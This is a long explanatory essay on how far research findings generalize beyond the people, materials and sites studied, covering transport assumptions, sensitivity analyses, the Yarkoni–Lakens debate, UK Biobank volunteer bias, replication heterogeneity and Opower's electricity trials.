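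Robertson and colleagues first assumed a strong form of exchangeability, in which people with the same measured characteristics have the same risks, not only the same effects, inside and outside the trial. They adjusted for 13 characteristics, including age, education, years and amount of smoking, diabetes and heart disease. They predicted that 8.7% of the target population would die within six years without CT screening, but the survey's records showed 15.0%.

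The X-rays are unlikely to explain the gap, because another large trial found that chest X-rays make no difference to death rates. The people who joined the screening trial must have been healthier in ways that the 13 characteristics did not capture. Most analyses of this kind have no outcomes from the target population to compare with, and this one would have looked sound without them.

Robertson and colleagues then assumed only that the risk ratio carries over, and applied it to the survey population's 15.0% risk of death. They estimated that CT screening would lower the risk of death by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 under the strong assumption and 0.5 in the trial. The risk ratio was 0.92 in all three analyses, so the choice of assumption affects the estimated number of lives saved much more than whether screening appears to save lives.

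They consider the second analysis more reasonable, and it does start from the right death rate. But it takes that rate from the survey, so matching it doesn't test whether the risk ratio carries over. Huitfeldt and colleagues also exclude all-cause mortality from their argument for the risk ratio, because no single treatment plausibly protects a person from every way of dying; CT scans, for example, can do little about a heart attack. If most of the extra deaths outside the trial came from causes other than lung cancer, screening would prevent fewer of them than a constant risk ratio implies, and the benefit would be closer to the trial's half a percentage point.

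### How wrong could the assumption be?

The smokers illustrate the most common objection, that two populations may differ in an effect modifier nobody measured. Researchers usually reply with a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they suppose that the assumption is false by a certain amount and recalculate.

In the simplest version, an unmeasured trait changes the drug's effect by a fixed number of points, and the trait is more common in the target population than among trial participants of the same age. The error in the transported effect is then

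(change in the effect due to the trait) × (difference in how common the trait is)

Suppose a gene makes the heart drug 8 points less effective, and carriers are 30 percentage points more common in the target population. The true effect there is −6.8 + 8 × 0.3, or −4.4 points. Carriers would have to be 85 percentage points more common to cancel the benefit. A doctor who finds a 30-point difference believable but an 85-point difference absurd could trust that the drug helps there while doubting how much.

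*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* covers traits that were recorded in the trial but not in the target population. Researchers can estimate from the trial how much the trait changes the treatment's effect, so they have to guess only how much its average differs between the trial and the target. If neither source recorded the trait, they have to guess both. The method in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) does not require them to specify a trait. They set a limit on how far outcomes in the target may depart from those of similar people in the trial, and calculate the full range of effects possible within that limit. Manski's bounds are similar but set no such limit.

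Researchers still need a basis for choosing the limit. Robertson and colleagues could have allowed for trial participants being healthier than they looked, but allowing for a death rate of 15.0% when the calculation gave 8.7% would have taken some boldness. A sensitivity analysis shows how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion, but not how large the error actually is.

Comparing several trials can help test the exchangeability condition. If it holds for each trial, people with the same characteristics should show the same effect in all of them, as *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses* (Markozannes, Vourli and Ntzani, 2021) explains. If their effects differ by more than chance would explain, the condition fails for at least one trial. Similar effects would be weaker evidence that it holds, because the trials could share a flaw, as the vitamin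 C studies did.

### Different versions of a treatment

Even when the people in two places are alike, the treatment they receive may differ. Suppose an operation lowers the risk of death by 6 percentage points when an experienced surgeon performs it and by 1 point otherwise. A trial in which experienced surgeons did 90% of the operations finds an average benefit of 5.5 points. In a region where they do 30%, the average benefit is 2.5 points even if the patients are identical, so adjusting for patients' characteristics will not reveal the difference.

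If the trial recorded who operated, researchers can reweight by surgeon much as they would by age. Pearl and Bareinboim regard the problem of versions as a special case of their theory. But a trial that randomizes surgery does not usually randomize which surgeon operates. If the experienced surgeons took the easier patients, the 6 points and the 1 point are confounded. Markozannes and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, that different versions lead to the same outcomes among similar patients. Researchers would have to defend that assumption as well.

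Taking part in a trial can also affect outcomes directly, although the calculation assumes that participation affects them only through the treatment assigned. For example, participants may take their pills more regularly because nurses telephone them, and the drug may work less well in a clinic that doesn't make these calls.

### Needing to know the answer first

Critics can also object that the method is circular. To leave the square off heart attacks, a researcher must already believe that people of the same age respond alike in Los Angeles and New York, and the surest way to find out is to run the trial again in New York. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, but they think no transfer is justified without that knowledge.

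They add that the demand is not new, and write that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Authors have long listed "threats" to external validity at the end of their papers, which makes them look careful without committing them to any assumption. A doctor who prescribes a drug based on a foreign trial is already assuming that the two populations are alike in some respects, and a diagram lets a colleague see which ones and disagree.

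The circularity is also less severe than it looks, because drawing the diagram requires knowing where two populations might differ, not by how much. A pharmacologist who knows how the body breaks down the HIV drug efavirenz can put a square, which marks a possible difference, on the gene variant that slows the process, and then measure how common the variant is. Researchers seldom have comparable knowledge of how a school reform or a job training program works, and whether other kinds of evidence can take its place is a separate question. An analyst who omits a square because they don't know where it belongs will still get a transport formula as precise as the pharmacologist's, but it may give the wrong answer.

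## Claims wider than the statistical model behind them

Transport calculations allow for differences between people. But a study also uses particular materials, tasks and laboratories, often only one of each, and the published conclusion rarely mentions them. If other materials would have given a different result, the confidence interval is too narrow for the conclusion. The five views disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it. Psychologists have argued about it most, partly because they often state their hypotheses in very general terms.

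### Three nouns and three verbs

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares two hypothetical titles for the same brain-imaging finding. In the first, a region of the brain reacts more to three nouns ("chair", "house" and "tree") than to three verbs ("run", "pay" and "speak"). The second makes the same claim about nouns and verbs in general. Nearly every researcher would choose the second, because the six words are of interest only as examples. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called the mistake behind such general titles the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

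Suppose that people recognize nouns and verbs equally fast on average, but that individual words differ, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. A researcher picks three nouns and three verbs at random and tests so many people that the standard error for the difference between these two sets of words is only 2 milliseconds. The random choice of words will typically make the two sets differ by about 33 milliseconds. The researcher calls any difference above 3.9 milliseconds significant, and will find one about 90% of the time. The finding is correct for the six words but wrong about nouns and verbs in general.

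Testing more people makes the false alarm more likely, because it shrinks the 2 milliseconds but not the 33. Using 30 nouns and 30 verbs helps, but the false alarm rate is still about 71% if the analysis ignores the differences between words.

Treating the words as a *fixed effect* means regarding them as the only words of interest. Treating them as a *random effect* means regarding them as a sample from a larger collection and adding their variation to the standard error, which here rises from 2 milliseconds to about 33. The fallacy is to calculate the standard error with words as a fixed effect and then make a claim about the larger collection.

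Psychologists already treat people as a random effect. Tal Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, explains why with the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's ink and take longer if the word is the name of a different color. The usual model is

response time = average time + average delay × C + this person's speed + this person's extra delay × C + error

where C is 1 if the word and the ink clash and 0 if they match. Suppose that the delay varies between people with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds and that single responses vary by 200. With 20 people and 100 trials of each kind per person, the standard error of the average delay is about 13 milliseconds. A model without the two personal terms would give about 6.

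Yarkoni simulated 20 such experiments, each with 20 new people. When the model left out the personal terms, the intervals were so narrow that each one excluded most of the other experiments' estimates. Including the terms made the intervals about as wide as they should be. But few psychologists include similar terms for the words, tasks and laboratories that they also want to generalize over.

### One video of one robber

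In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. They were later worse at picking the robber out of a lineup than people who had listed American states and capitals instead. The researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*. In 2014 Alogna and colleagues reported a large replication by laboratories in several countries. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to make the correct identification. When they waited 20 minutes before giving the description, the difference was 16 points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 20. Alogna and colleagues called the effect robust.

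All the laboratories used the same video and lineup, so their data show how the effect varies between people and between laboratories, but not between robbers. Any peculiarity of the video could shift every laboratory's result, much as the faulty instrument shifted every reading by the same amount.

Yarkoni reanalyzed the data with an extra term for variation in everything that the study held constant but the general claim covers. Yarkoni could not estimate the size of this variation from the data, so he tried several values. Setting it to zero gives the conventional result, a clear effect. Adding even a modest amount widens the interval enough to include an effect of zero. Yarkoni concluded that on very conservative assumptions little can be learned from the study about verbal overshadowing in general, and that on more realistic ones "it tells us essentially nothing".

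The published percentages give a standard error of about 2 points for the 16-point effect. If the effect varies between videos with standard deviation *s*, the standard error for the average over all videos is √(2² + *s*²), because the study used only one video.

| Assumed variation between videos (*s*) | 95% interval for the average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 12 to 20 points |
| 5 points | 5 to 27 points |
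| 8 points | 0 to 32 points |
| 10 points | −4 to 36 points |

A negative loss would mean that describing the robber helps. More laboratories and more participants would reduce only the 2 points. Showing each participant one of 20 different videos would narrow the interval much more. With *s* at 10 points and the same number of people, the interval would then be about 10 to 22.

The top row depends on the strongest assumption in the table, that every video would produce exactly the same effect. The study itself gives a reason to doubt this, since merely delaying the description changed the effect by 12 points. A defender of the study can still prefer that row, because the rows differ only in their assumptions. A researcher who accepts the strict view can keep the top row and limit the claim to this video, but one who thinks of data as draws from a distribution has to say whether that distribution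 contains other videos.

Other evidence favors a general effect. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, a later computer-modeling paper, accepts that the replication showed the effect is robust, but finds that the results of single-trial tests depend heavily on the item shown. It adds that several studies with many trials per person have replicated well. If those trials used different faces, they are better evidence for a general claim than showing the same robbery to thousands more people.

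Some researchers have data on the kind of variation that Yarkoni had to assume. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, looked at a test in which an animal must reach around a transparent cylinder, without bumping into it, to get food. Squirrel monkeys in Kyoto had a median score of 5%, and those in St Andrews had 60%. No monkey in Kyoto scored above the St Andrews median. If the Kyoto animals had been Tonkean macaques, researchers might have concluded that macaques have less self-control than squirrel monkeys. In simulations, Farrar and colleagues found that some comparisons between species would have a false positive rate closer to 50% than 5%. That result applies to animals from one or two sites and is not direct evidence about psychology experiments on people.

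### Testing instead of generalizing

The psychologist Daniel Lakens, who reviewed Yarkoni's paper, replied that psychologists start with a general hypothesis rather than generalizing from their data. They deduce a prediction from the hypothesis and check whether the prediction comes true. If it does, the hypothesis has survived a test. Lakens takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that any number of observations could show a theory to be true, or even probable.

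On this account, the statistical model doesn't have to cover everything the hypothesis covers, because the hypothesis is a deliberate simplification. In Lakens's example, someone can propose that ice cream makes people happy without believing it of every flavor in every climate, and can revise the proposal after finding that bacon ice cream doesn't. Lakens still wants researchers to test new people and procedures, because this gives a false hypothesis more chances to fail. They should treat a factor as random if they have reason to think it affects the result, but a model that allowed for every conceivable source of variation would never detect an effect. In one perception study, two of the seven participants were its authors, which is harmless if everyone's senses work alike.

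Yarkoni answers in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)* that it is valid to conclude that a theory is false when a prediction it implies fails, but not that it is true when the prediction succeeds. In practice, a prediction may also fail because some other assumption is false, such as that the instructions were clear. Psychologists mostly report predictions that succeeded, and Yarkoni compares concluding from these that the theory is true to arguing that if God loves us all, the sky should be blue, and the sky is blue, so God loves us all.

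The argument would be valid if the prediction could succeed only when the theory is true. That is almost never the case in psychology, because the words used in the two conditions might differ in some irrelevant way, or the participants might guess what the experimenter wants. Yarkoni therefore settles on a weaker version, in which the theory is probably true because the result occurred and would have been unlikely otherwise. Researchers can reason this way, but they have to show that the result would be unlikely if the theory were false.

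The false positive rate greatly affects how much a positive result supports a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher thinks a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and the study will find the predicted effect 80% of the time if it is true. If the false positive rate is 5%, a positive result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 94%. If the rate is 50%, as in the worst animal comparisons, a positive result raises that probability only to 62%.

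Popper would have objected to giving a hypothesis a probability. But Lakens also wants severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail, and a test that a false hypothesis passes half the time isn't severe. To claim that a test was severe, a researcher has to assume that the chosen words or video had little to do with the result. Lakens's reply therefore still requires this assumption, but as part of judging the test instead of drawing the conclusion.

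Someone could avoid the assumption by saying only that the hypothesis has not failed yet and drawing no conclusion about the next video, which is roughly where Popper was willing to stop. But a police force deciding whether witnesses should describe a suspect before seeing a lineup needs to know what will happen with other faces.

Lakens and two colleagues raised a different objection in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They argue that Yarkoni's proposal cannot work because nobody can define the full collection of ways to produce or measure something like "moral judgment". The table above has the same problem, since it treats the video as a random draw from a collection of videos that nobody can define. This is a good reason not to trust any particular wide interval, but it doesn't make the narrow interval more suitable for the general claim.

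*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) recommends relying on theories instead, much as Rothman does in epidemiology. It argues that generality comes from a theory that explains what different cases have in common. It adds that past behavior is an especially poor guide to future behavior in psychology, because people act differently once they know more.

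A theory's predictions determine how far it can replace varied evidence. Yarkoni gives the example of Einstein, who predicted in 1907 that gravity would shift the color of light. Physicists took almost 50 years to confirm the shift, but hardly anyone would have expected it without the theory, so confirming it was strong evidence for the theory. Psychologists more often predict that one group will score higher than another. The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out in 1967 that any two groups differ at least slightly, so with enough data such a prediction has about an even chance of coming true even if the theory is worthless.

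### Narrow claims can be wrong too

Yarkoni's preprint distinguishes "fast" generalization, which assumes that a finding holds everywhere until someone shows otherwise, from "slow" generalization, which assumes that it holds only in very similar situations. A 2008 experiment reported that seeing words related to cleanliness made people's moral judgments less severe. A researcher generalizing fast would conclude that cleanliness does this to people in general, while one generalizing slowly would limit the conclusion to undergraduates at Plymouth and the 40 words and six moral dilemmas used in the experiment. Yarkoni thinks that a few hundred varied studies might justify the fast conclusion.

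Gelman agrees with almost all of this in a blog post, *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, but thinks even the slow conclusion can be too strong. Someone who rolls a die ten times and gets three sixes shouldn't conclude that this die lands on six 30% of the time. A fair die gives three or more sixes in about 22% of ten-roll attempts.

His other, less obvious example is a survey of 3,000 parents in which the most attractive ones had daughters 8% more often than the rest. With 3,000 births, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 percentage points even if the two groups were equal in size. Known differences in the share of girls between large groups are mostly well under one point, so a survey of this size could hardly detect a real difference. It would be a mistake to conclude even that attractive American parents in that year were more likely to have girls.

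A narrow claim therefore protects a researcher from only one error. The claim about Plymouth students is still about how the words affected them, and chance could have produced the difference between the groups.

Gelman would think of each experiment as one of many possible experiments, each with its own effect, even if only one has taken place. The table for the robbery videos is based on this structure. Gelman also warns against the words "fixed" and "random", because economists use "fixed" for effects that they estimate separately without assuming any distribution for them, while a psychologist may mean something else by it.

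### Saying where a finding stops

A modest remedy is for researchers to state the limits they expect on how far their findings generalize. Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed this in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (2017). They noted that few papers identify the population they are about, and fewer explain why the people, situations and materials they used represent it, so readers assume the broadest claim. They want the discussion section of every research paper to include a statement that identifies the population and gives this explanation.

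In such a statement about the robbery study, the researchers might write that they expect the same result from adults in other countries, because many laboratories found it, but don't know whether it would hold for other faces or for a robbery seen in person. A reader could otherwise learn this only by noticing in the methods section that the study used a single video.

The statement would also help settle later arguments. Gelman complains that authors often mention the conditions their finding depends on only after someone else has failed to reproduce it. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay argue in *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) that people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly after the fact, so it is often impossible to decide whether a study was a direct replication. Authors who have said that the video shouldn't matter cannot easily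 blame a failed replication on a new video.

There is less evidence about how the statements work in practice. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has published *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, which advises authors to describe the population they mean and discuss how race, status, nationality and culture might change the result. The examples show that some authors write good statements, but not how many papers have one or whether it affects how others cite the finding.

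A statement of limits also does not widen the confidence interval, and authors can list only the limits they have thought of. The statement works best as a public prediction that other researchers can check.

### Why the broad version comes easily

These warnings date back at least to the 1960s, when the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman made Clark's point about words. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* describes the same worry in an earlier crisis of confidence in social psychology. Epstein, a critic from that period, thought that even a replicable result was unlikely to hold if the materials changed slightly.

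Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, suggest that researchers keep overgeneralizing partly because people do it automatically. Part of their argument is that finding the exact scope of a claim about 100 people who all differ in some way would mean considering every way of dividing them into those it applies to and those it doesn't. There are 2<sup>100</sup> such ways, more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Considering only three yes-or-no traits gives eight kinds of people and 256 possible scopes, but five traits give more than four billion scopes. Everyone therefore has to ignore most of the conditions that might matter.

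They also cite experiments on memory and judgment. Participants in one study tried to memorize statements about invented animals, some about "many" of them and some about the whole kind. They misremembered 63.5% of the "many" statements as being about the whole kind, and did so about equally often with or without a distracting second task. In another study, people who heard that 30% of "lorches" had some feature tended to accept the sentence "Lorches have this feature". Other participants, told that the sentence was true, estimated that over 90% of lorches had it. So a writer can use a general sentence to describe a minority, and readers will take it to be about nearly everyone.

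Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in these studies were Western and the animals fictional. People also don't generalize from everything they see, since meeting many counterexamples often fails to change a stereotype. It is harder to establish whether the habit is automatic in scientists, who have training and reviewers to restrain them. DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found that 89% contained general, unqualified statements of results in the title, highlights or abstract. An automatic tendency could explain this, but so could a wish for attention or journals that ask for short titles. Lakens doubts that authors who write such titles expect their findings to hold everywhere.

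Readers in the same research judged results stated in general terms to be more important and more widely applicable. Summaries can widen a claim further. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported in 2025 that most of the ten language models they tested summarized scientific texts in broader terms than the originals, even when asked to be accurate. They also found that the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

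## How well findings carry over to other populations

Researchers can sometimes check whether unstudied people resemble studied ones by obtaining records on the people a study missed, or by running the same experiment in dozens of places. In such checks, the direction of an effect has usually carried over better than its size, with some important exceptions.

### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank, Elwood's example of a good unrepresentative study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centers. Between 2006 and 2010, 503,317 of them joined. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (2017), Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues compared the volunteers with the people who did not join and with national surveys. Participation was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Among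 men aged 45 to 54, 15% of the volunteers smoked, compared with 22% of the general population, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9%. At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rate was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women.

UK Biobank's volunteers are unsuitable for estimating how many British people smoke or how many will die in a given year. Fry and colleagues still think that the relationships between exposures and diseases found in these volunteers may be widely generalizable, and Rothman agrees.

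Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank against representative, general population*, compared UK Biobank with 18 pooled English and Scottish health surveys, in which an average of 68% of the people approached had taken part. They kept the 89,895 survey participants of the same ages as UK Biobank's and used national death records for both groups. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who never had, compared with 1.99 times in the surveys.

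In a comparison of 17 risk factors for cardiovascular death, from marital status to blood pressure and lung function, every association had the same direction in UK Biobank and the comparison group. The ratios differed modestly for four of the seven social and behavioral factors, and most of these were larger in UK Biobank. The ratio for smoking and lung cancer was smaller there.

This is good evidence about strong, familiar risk factors, which Batty and colleagues chose in order to test the cohort. It is less informative about weak associations, which a small distortion could create or erase. The comparison surveys also had no data from about a third of the people they approached, so a bias that affects all volunteers could have distorted both sets of results in the same way.

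Alcohol may be an example of this. Batty and colleagues found more cardiovascular deaths among non-drinkers than among drinkers in both data sets. Emmanuel Stamatakis and colleagues then reweighted UK Biobank to match the public's social characteristics and habits. Before weighting, people who drank at least five times a week had a cardiovascular death rate 0.63 times that of people who never drank. After weighting, the ratio was 0.99 and the apparent protection was gone, but the 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.50 is compatible with substantial benefit or harm. Most other associations changed little.

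### When volunteering changes the answer

A later study, *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024), was much less reassuring. It compared UK Biobank with the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. From a 5% sample of census records, the researchers kept the 687,491 people who were the right age for UK Biobank and lived near its assessment centers. They calculated 21 associations between pairs of characteristics, such as age, employment and health, in both datasets, and all 21 differed.

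In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, compared with 30 points among the volunteers. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely among the volunteers.

An association can reverse like this when poor health affects volunteering differently in the groups being compared, as in the invented case of heavy drinking and strokes. Older people have more free time, so healthy ones may volunteer in large numbers while those in poor health mostly stay away. If poor health had reduced volunteering by the same proportion at both ages, the older volunteers would still have been sicker than the younger ones.

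To correct the bias, van Alten and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of people who seldom volunteer. This removed 87% of the bias on average, but the test favored the method because the weights were built from the same characteristics whose associations were being corrected. When they recalculated the weights for each association without the two characteristics involved, the weights removed about 69%. Weighting also made the estimates less precise. After weighting, the 491,268 volunteers provided about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000 people.

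Batty's findings and van Alten's conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different outcomes. Poor health can keep someone from accepting an invitation to take part, but a death seven years later can be linked to that decision only through health problems the person already had. Selective participation should therefore bias associations with current health more than associations with later deaths. An epidemiologist would also adjust for other differences before interpreting the raw link between health and employment as causal. But van Alten and colleagues point out that ordinary adjustment does not remove the bias if the adjusted characteristics themselves influence who takes part.

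Weighting can also change associations with later deaths. Before weighting, volunteers who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than seven and a half hours a week. After weighting, the ratio was 2.03. Inactivity was associated with a higher death rate in both analyses, but the excess rose from 34% to 103%, a difference that would matter to a government deciding whether to pay for exercise programs.

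### Volunteers' genes

Being invited to join a study doesn't change a person's genes, so genetic findings might seem safer to generalize. A *genome-wide association study* searches the DNA for places where a common one-letter difference goes with some trait, and many such studies use data from UK Biobank.

Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, weighted the UK Biobank volunteers to match a national health survey on 14 variables and repeated the genetic analysis for 19 traits. Of the 1,690 genetic variants that reached significance with or without weights, about 25% had an effect at least a fifth smaller after weighting, and about 17% had one at least a fifth larger. They found no evidence that any effect changed direction.

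These percentages probably exaggerate the distortion. Weighting reduced the effective sample from about 280,000 people to about 100,000, which makes every estimate noisier. For a variant that only just reached significance, the extra noise would move the estimate by a fifth or more about 40% of the time, even if volunteering had nothing to do with genes. Estimates for variants with stronger evidence would move less, so noise could explain many of the changes but perhaps not all.

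A better check uses a trait for which the right answer is known, such as sex. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* explains that no known mechanism would make a genetic variant outside the sex chromosomes more common in women than in men. A standard analysis of UK Biobank nevertheless attributes 2.1% of the variation in sex to such variants, with a P value far below one in a billion. This is probably because some variants affect volunteering differently in men and women. With Schoeler and colleagues' weights, the figure fell to 1.2%, which chance could explain.

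Larger distortions appeared in comparisons between traits. The genetic correlation between insomnia and risk-taking, which measures how far the same variants affect both, was 0.02 without weights and 0.31 with them. The average change across 153 pairs of traits was only 0.07, and five changes were statistically significant. Seventeen correlations switched sign, none significantly. Results for education, diet, smoking and body weight changed most, while those for cholesterol and blood pressure changed less. This makes sense if the bias comes from volunteering, since education is much more closely related than cholesterol to whether people answer a letter from researchers.

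Corrections can give conflicting results. Schoeler and colleagues found that weighting significantly changed the heritability estimates for five traits, lowering four of them. The 2025 paper on volunteer bias found that correcting for it increased genetic effects and heritability. Different traits and weights may account for some of the conflict, but it is not yet settled whether UK Biobank overstates or understates genetic effects in general.

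### The same experiment in many countries

Psychologists have tested whether findings carry over by giving people in many places the same materials. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings with 125 samples totaling 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, using about half of the samples for each finding. Fifteen of the 28 retests (54%) produced a significant effect in the original direction, and 21 of the 28 produced a smaller effect than the original.

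Most of the 13 effects that failed to replicate seem to have been absent, or much smaller than first reported, in nearly every population sampled. If they had been real in some countries and absent in others, the results would have varied a good deal from sample to sample, and they mostly did not. Klein and colleagues measured effects in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. Only one of the 28 effects varied between samples with a standard deviation above 0.20 on this scale. The original estimates were probably too large even for the people originally studied, so the failed replications don't show that about half of psychology's findings fail to carry over to other populations.

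The finding that effects varied little is also limited by the size of the samples, which averaged only about 120 people. A statistical test detected variation between samples in 11 of the 28 effects, but it could have missed variation in others. Suppose an effect averages 0.2 and varies between places with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is close to zero in some places and close to 0.4 in others. With 60 samples of 120 people, each split into two equal groups, the usual test would miss this variation slightly more than half the time.

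An effect that is zero everywhere does not vary between populations. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017) looks only at the 14 effects that held up in an earlier project of the same kind, and finds some variation between samples in all of them. On average, real differences accounted for 40% of the spread in the results, a percentage called I², and sampling error accounted for the rest. The median I² in 705 meta-analyses, which combine separate studies of the same subject, was 71%.

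I² can mislead because it depends on study size. With small samples, chance accounts for most of the spread, so I² is low even if the true effects differ widely. Linden and Hönekopp (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, therefore measured τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects. They surveyed 150 meta-analyses in cognitive, organizational and social psychology and 57 sets of close replications, in which teams copied one original study as exactly as they could. The true effects varied moderately in the close replications and very widely in the meta-analyses.

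One of their illustrations has an average effect of 0.45 and a τ of 0.33. About 95% of the true effects then lie between −0.20 and 1.10, so the next study of the same subject could find a very large effect or a small one in the opposite direction. They also found that larger effects tended to vary more, and that the study characteristics meta-analysts had recorded explained little of the variation. This is a problem for transport calculations, which require knowing the characteristics on which an effect depends.

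### People, designs and analyses

Studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues separated variation between populations, designs and analyses by collecting projects in which only one of these varied. For populations, they used projects like *Many Labs 2*, which kept the same design and analysis everywhere. For designs, they used projects that randomly assigned people from one population to different experiments on the same hypothesis, including one that compared 45 designs for testing how competition affects moral behavior. For analyses, they used projects that gave the same data to many analysts.

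The factor H measures how much results vary between populations. To allow for this variation, a researcher has to multiply a study's standard error by H. An H of 1 means the results differ no more than chance would explain.

| What varied | Estimates | Median H | Range of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 |
| The study design | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 |
| The analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 |

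Based on these figures, people in two countries may respond more alike to one questionnaire than people in one country respond to two questionnaires meant to test the same idea. This supports Yarkoni's side of the argument over the robbery video, because testing the same video in more laboratories measures variation between groups of people, which has usually been small, but not variation between test materials, which has usually been large.

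Even an H of 2 can make a significant result much less likely to be correct. Suppose that 30% of the hypotheses researchers test are true, and that a study has a 90% chance of detecting a true one. If H is 1, a significant result is correct 88.5% of the time. If H is 2, it is correct 49.2% of the time as a claim about the average over all the populations, designs and analyses that researchers could reasonably have used.

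The lower rows of the table rest on little evidence, since the design estimates come from two papers and the analysis estimates from three. One of the analysis estimates falls from 12.69 to 2.72 without two outliers. Critics of projects with many analysts also say that a vague hypothesis leads analysts to answer different questions, which makes their disagreement look greater than it is. H has the same weakness as I², because a larger study has a smaller standard error and so a larger H for the same real variation. τ doesn't have this problem, and it also shows more variation between designs than between populations. Where Holzmeister and colleagues could compare values of τ on the scale of Cohen's d, the median was 0.23 between designs and 0.06 between populations.

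The evidence that effects differ little between populations also comes almost entirely from psychology, and often from effects that were close to zero everywhere. It doesn't show that the effects of drugs, school reforms or job programs vary as little.

### Letters about electricity

A large set of field trials leads to a different conclusion about how much places matter. The American company Opower sends households a letter comparing their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggesting ways to save. Utilities randomly choose which customers receive it, so nearly every program is also an experiment. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analyzed 111 of these trials, run at 58 utilities with 8.6 million households.

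The letters reduced electricity use at every site, by an estimated 0.50% to 2.63% in the first year and 1.31% on average. An estimate of the reduction from one site could therefore have been wrong by a factor of five at another. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, when chance would typically account for only 0.18. Their ratio of 2.5 corresponds to an H well above the median for populations in psychology, although the treatment hardly changed from one place to the next. The trials, with about 77,000 households each, were big enough to reveal differences that small experiments would have hidden.

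Allcott then used only the first ten trials to predict the savings in the other 101. This should have been a favorable case, because the ten trials covered 508,000 households in different parts of the country, with detailed records on each one. He used two standard methods to adjust for characteristics that affected the savings, such as electric heating, swimming pools and house size. The methods predicted savings of about 1.67% and 1.92% at the later sites. The actual average was 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by between a third and a half. Across the whole country, the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity a year.

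Bad luck with the first ten sites is unlikely to explain why the predictions missed by 0.41 and 0.66 points. If those sites had been chosen at random from the 111, their average would typically have differed from that of the rest by about 0.15 points.

The method that used more of Allcott's information had the larger error. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes. Because 12% of homes at the first ten sites had it, compared with 36% at the later ones, the method raised its prediction by 0.24 points. But households at the later sites saved less, for reasons unrelated to heating. Adjusting correctly for heating made the prediction worse because a larger difference in the opposite direction remained uncorrected. Across individual sites, the predictions did not correlate with actual savings.

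Allcott had only averages for the later sites, and records on each household might have improved the predictions a little. When he predicted each of the first ten sites from the other nine, a more flexible method reduced the typical error by about 5%, which is small compared with an error of a third or more.

None of this is a reason to prefer a weaker study because it is local. Allcott also estimated the savings without the randomized control groups, by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters began. Predictions from randomized trials at other sites were biased, but they were closer to a site's true savings than these estimates from the site itself.

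### When the direction changes

The letters saved electricity at every site, but the direction of an effect may not carry over to other populations. The standard example is hormone treatment after menopause. Early studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones, and a later trial found more. Hernán and colleagues traced the conflict largely to differences in age and time since menopause.

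The average effect of hormone therapy can have opposite signs in two studies even if each woman would respond the same way in both. Suppose the therapy prevents two heart attacks a year per 1,000 women who recently went through menopause, and causes two per 1,000 women who went through it long ago. A study will correctly find 1.2 fewer heart attacks a year per 1,000 women if 80% of them went through menopause recently, and 1.2 more if only 20% did.

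Researchers can sometimes tell in advance whether a treatment could have opposite effects on different people. A letter about electricity gives hardly anyone a reason to use more of it, so most people will probably save a little or nothing. A hormone acts on many parts of the body and may help in some ways and harm in others. The direction of an effect is safer to generalize when it is hard to see how the treatment could do the opposite to some people. That judgment can still be wrong, and it requires knowledge of the treatment that no number of successful replications can provide.

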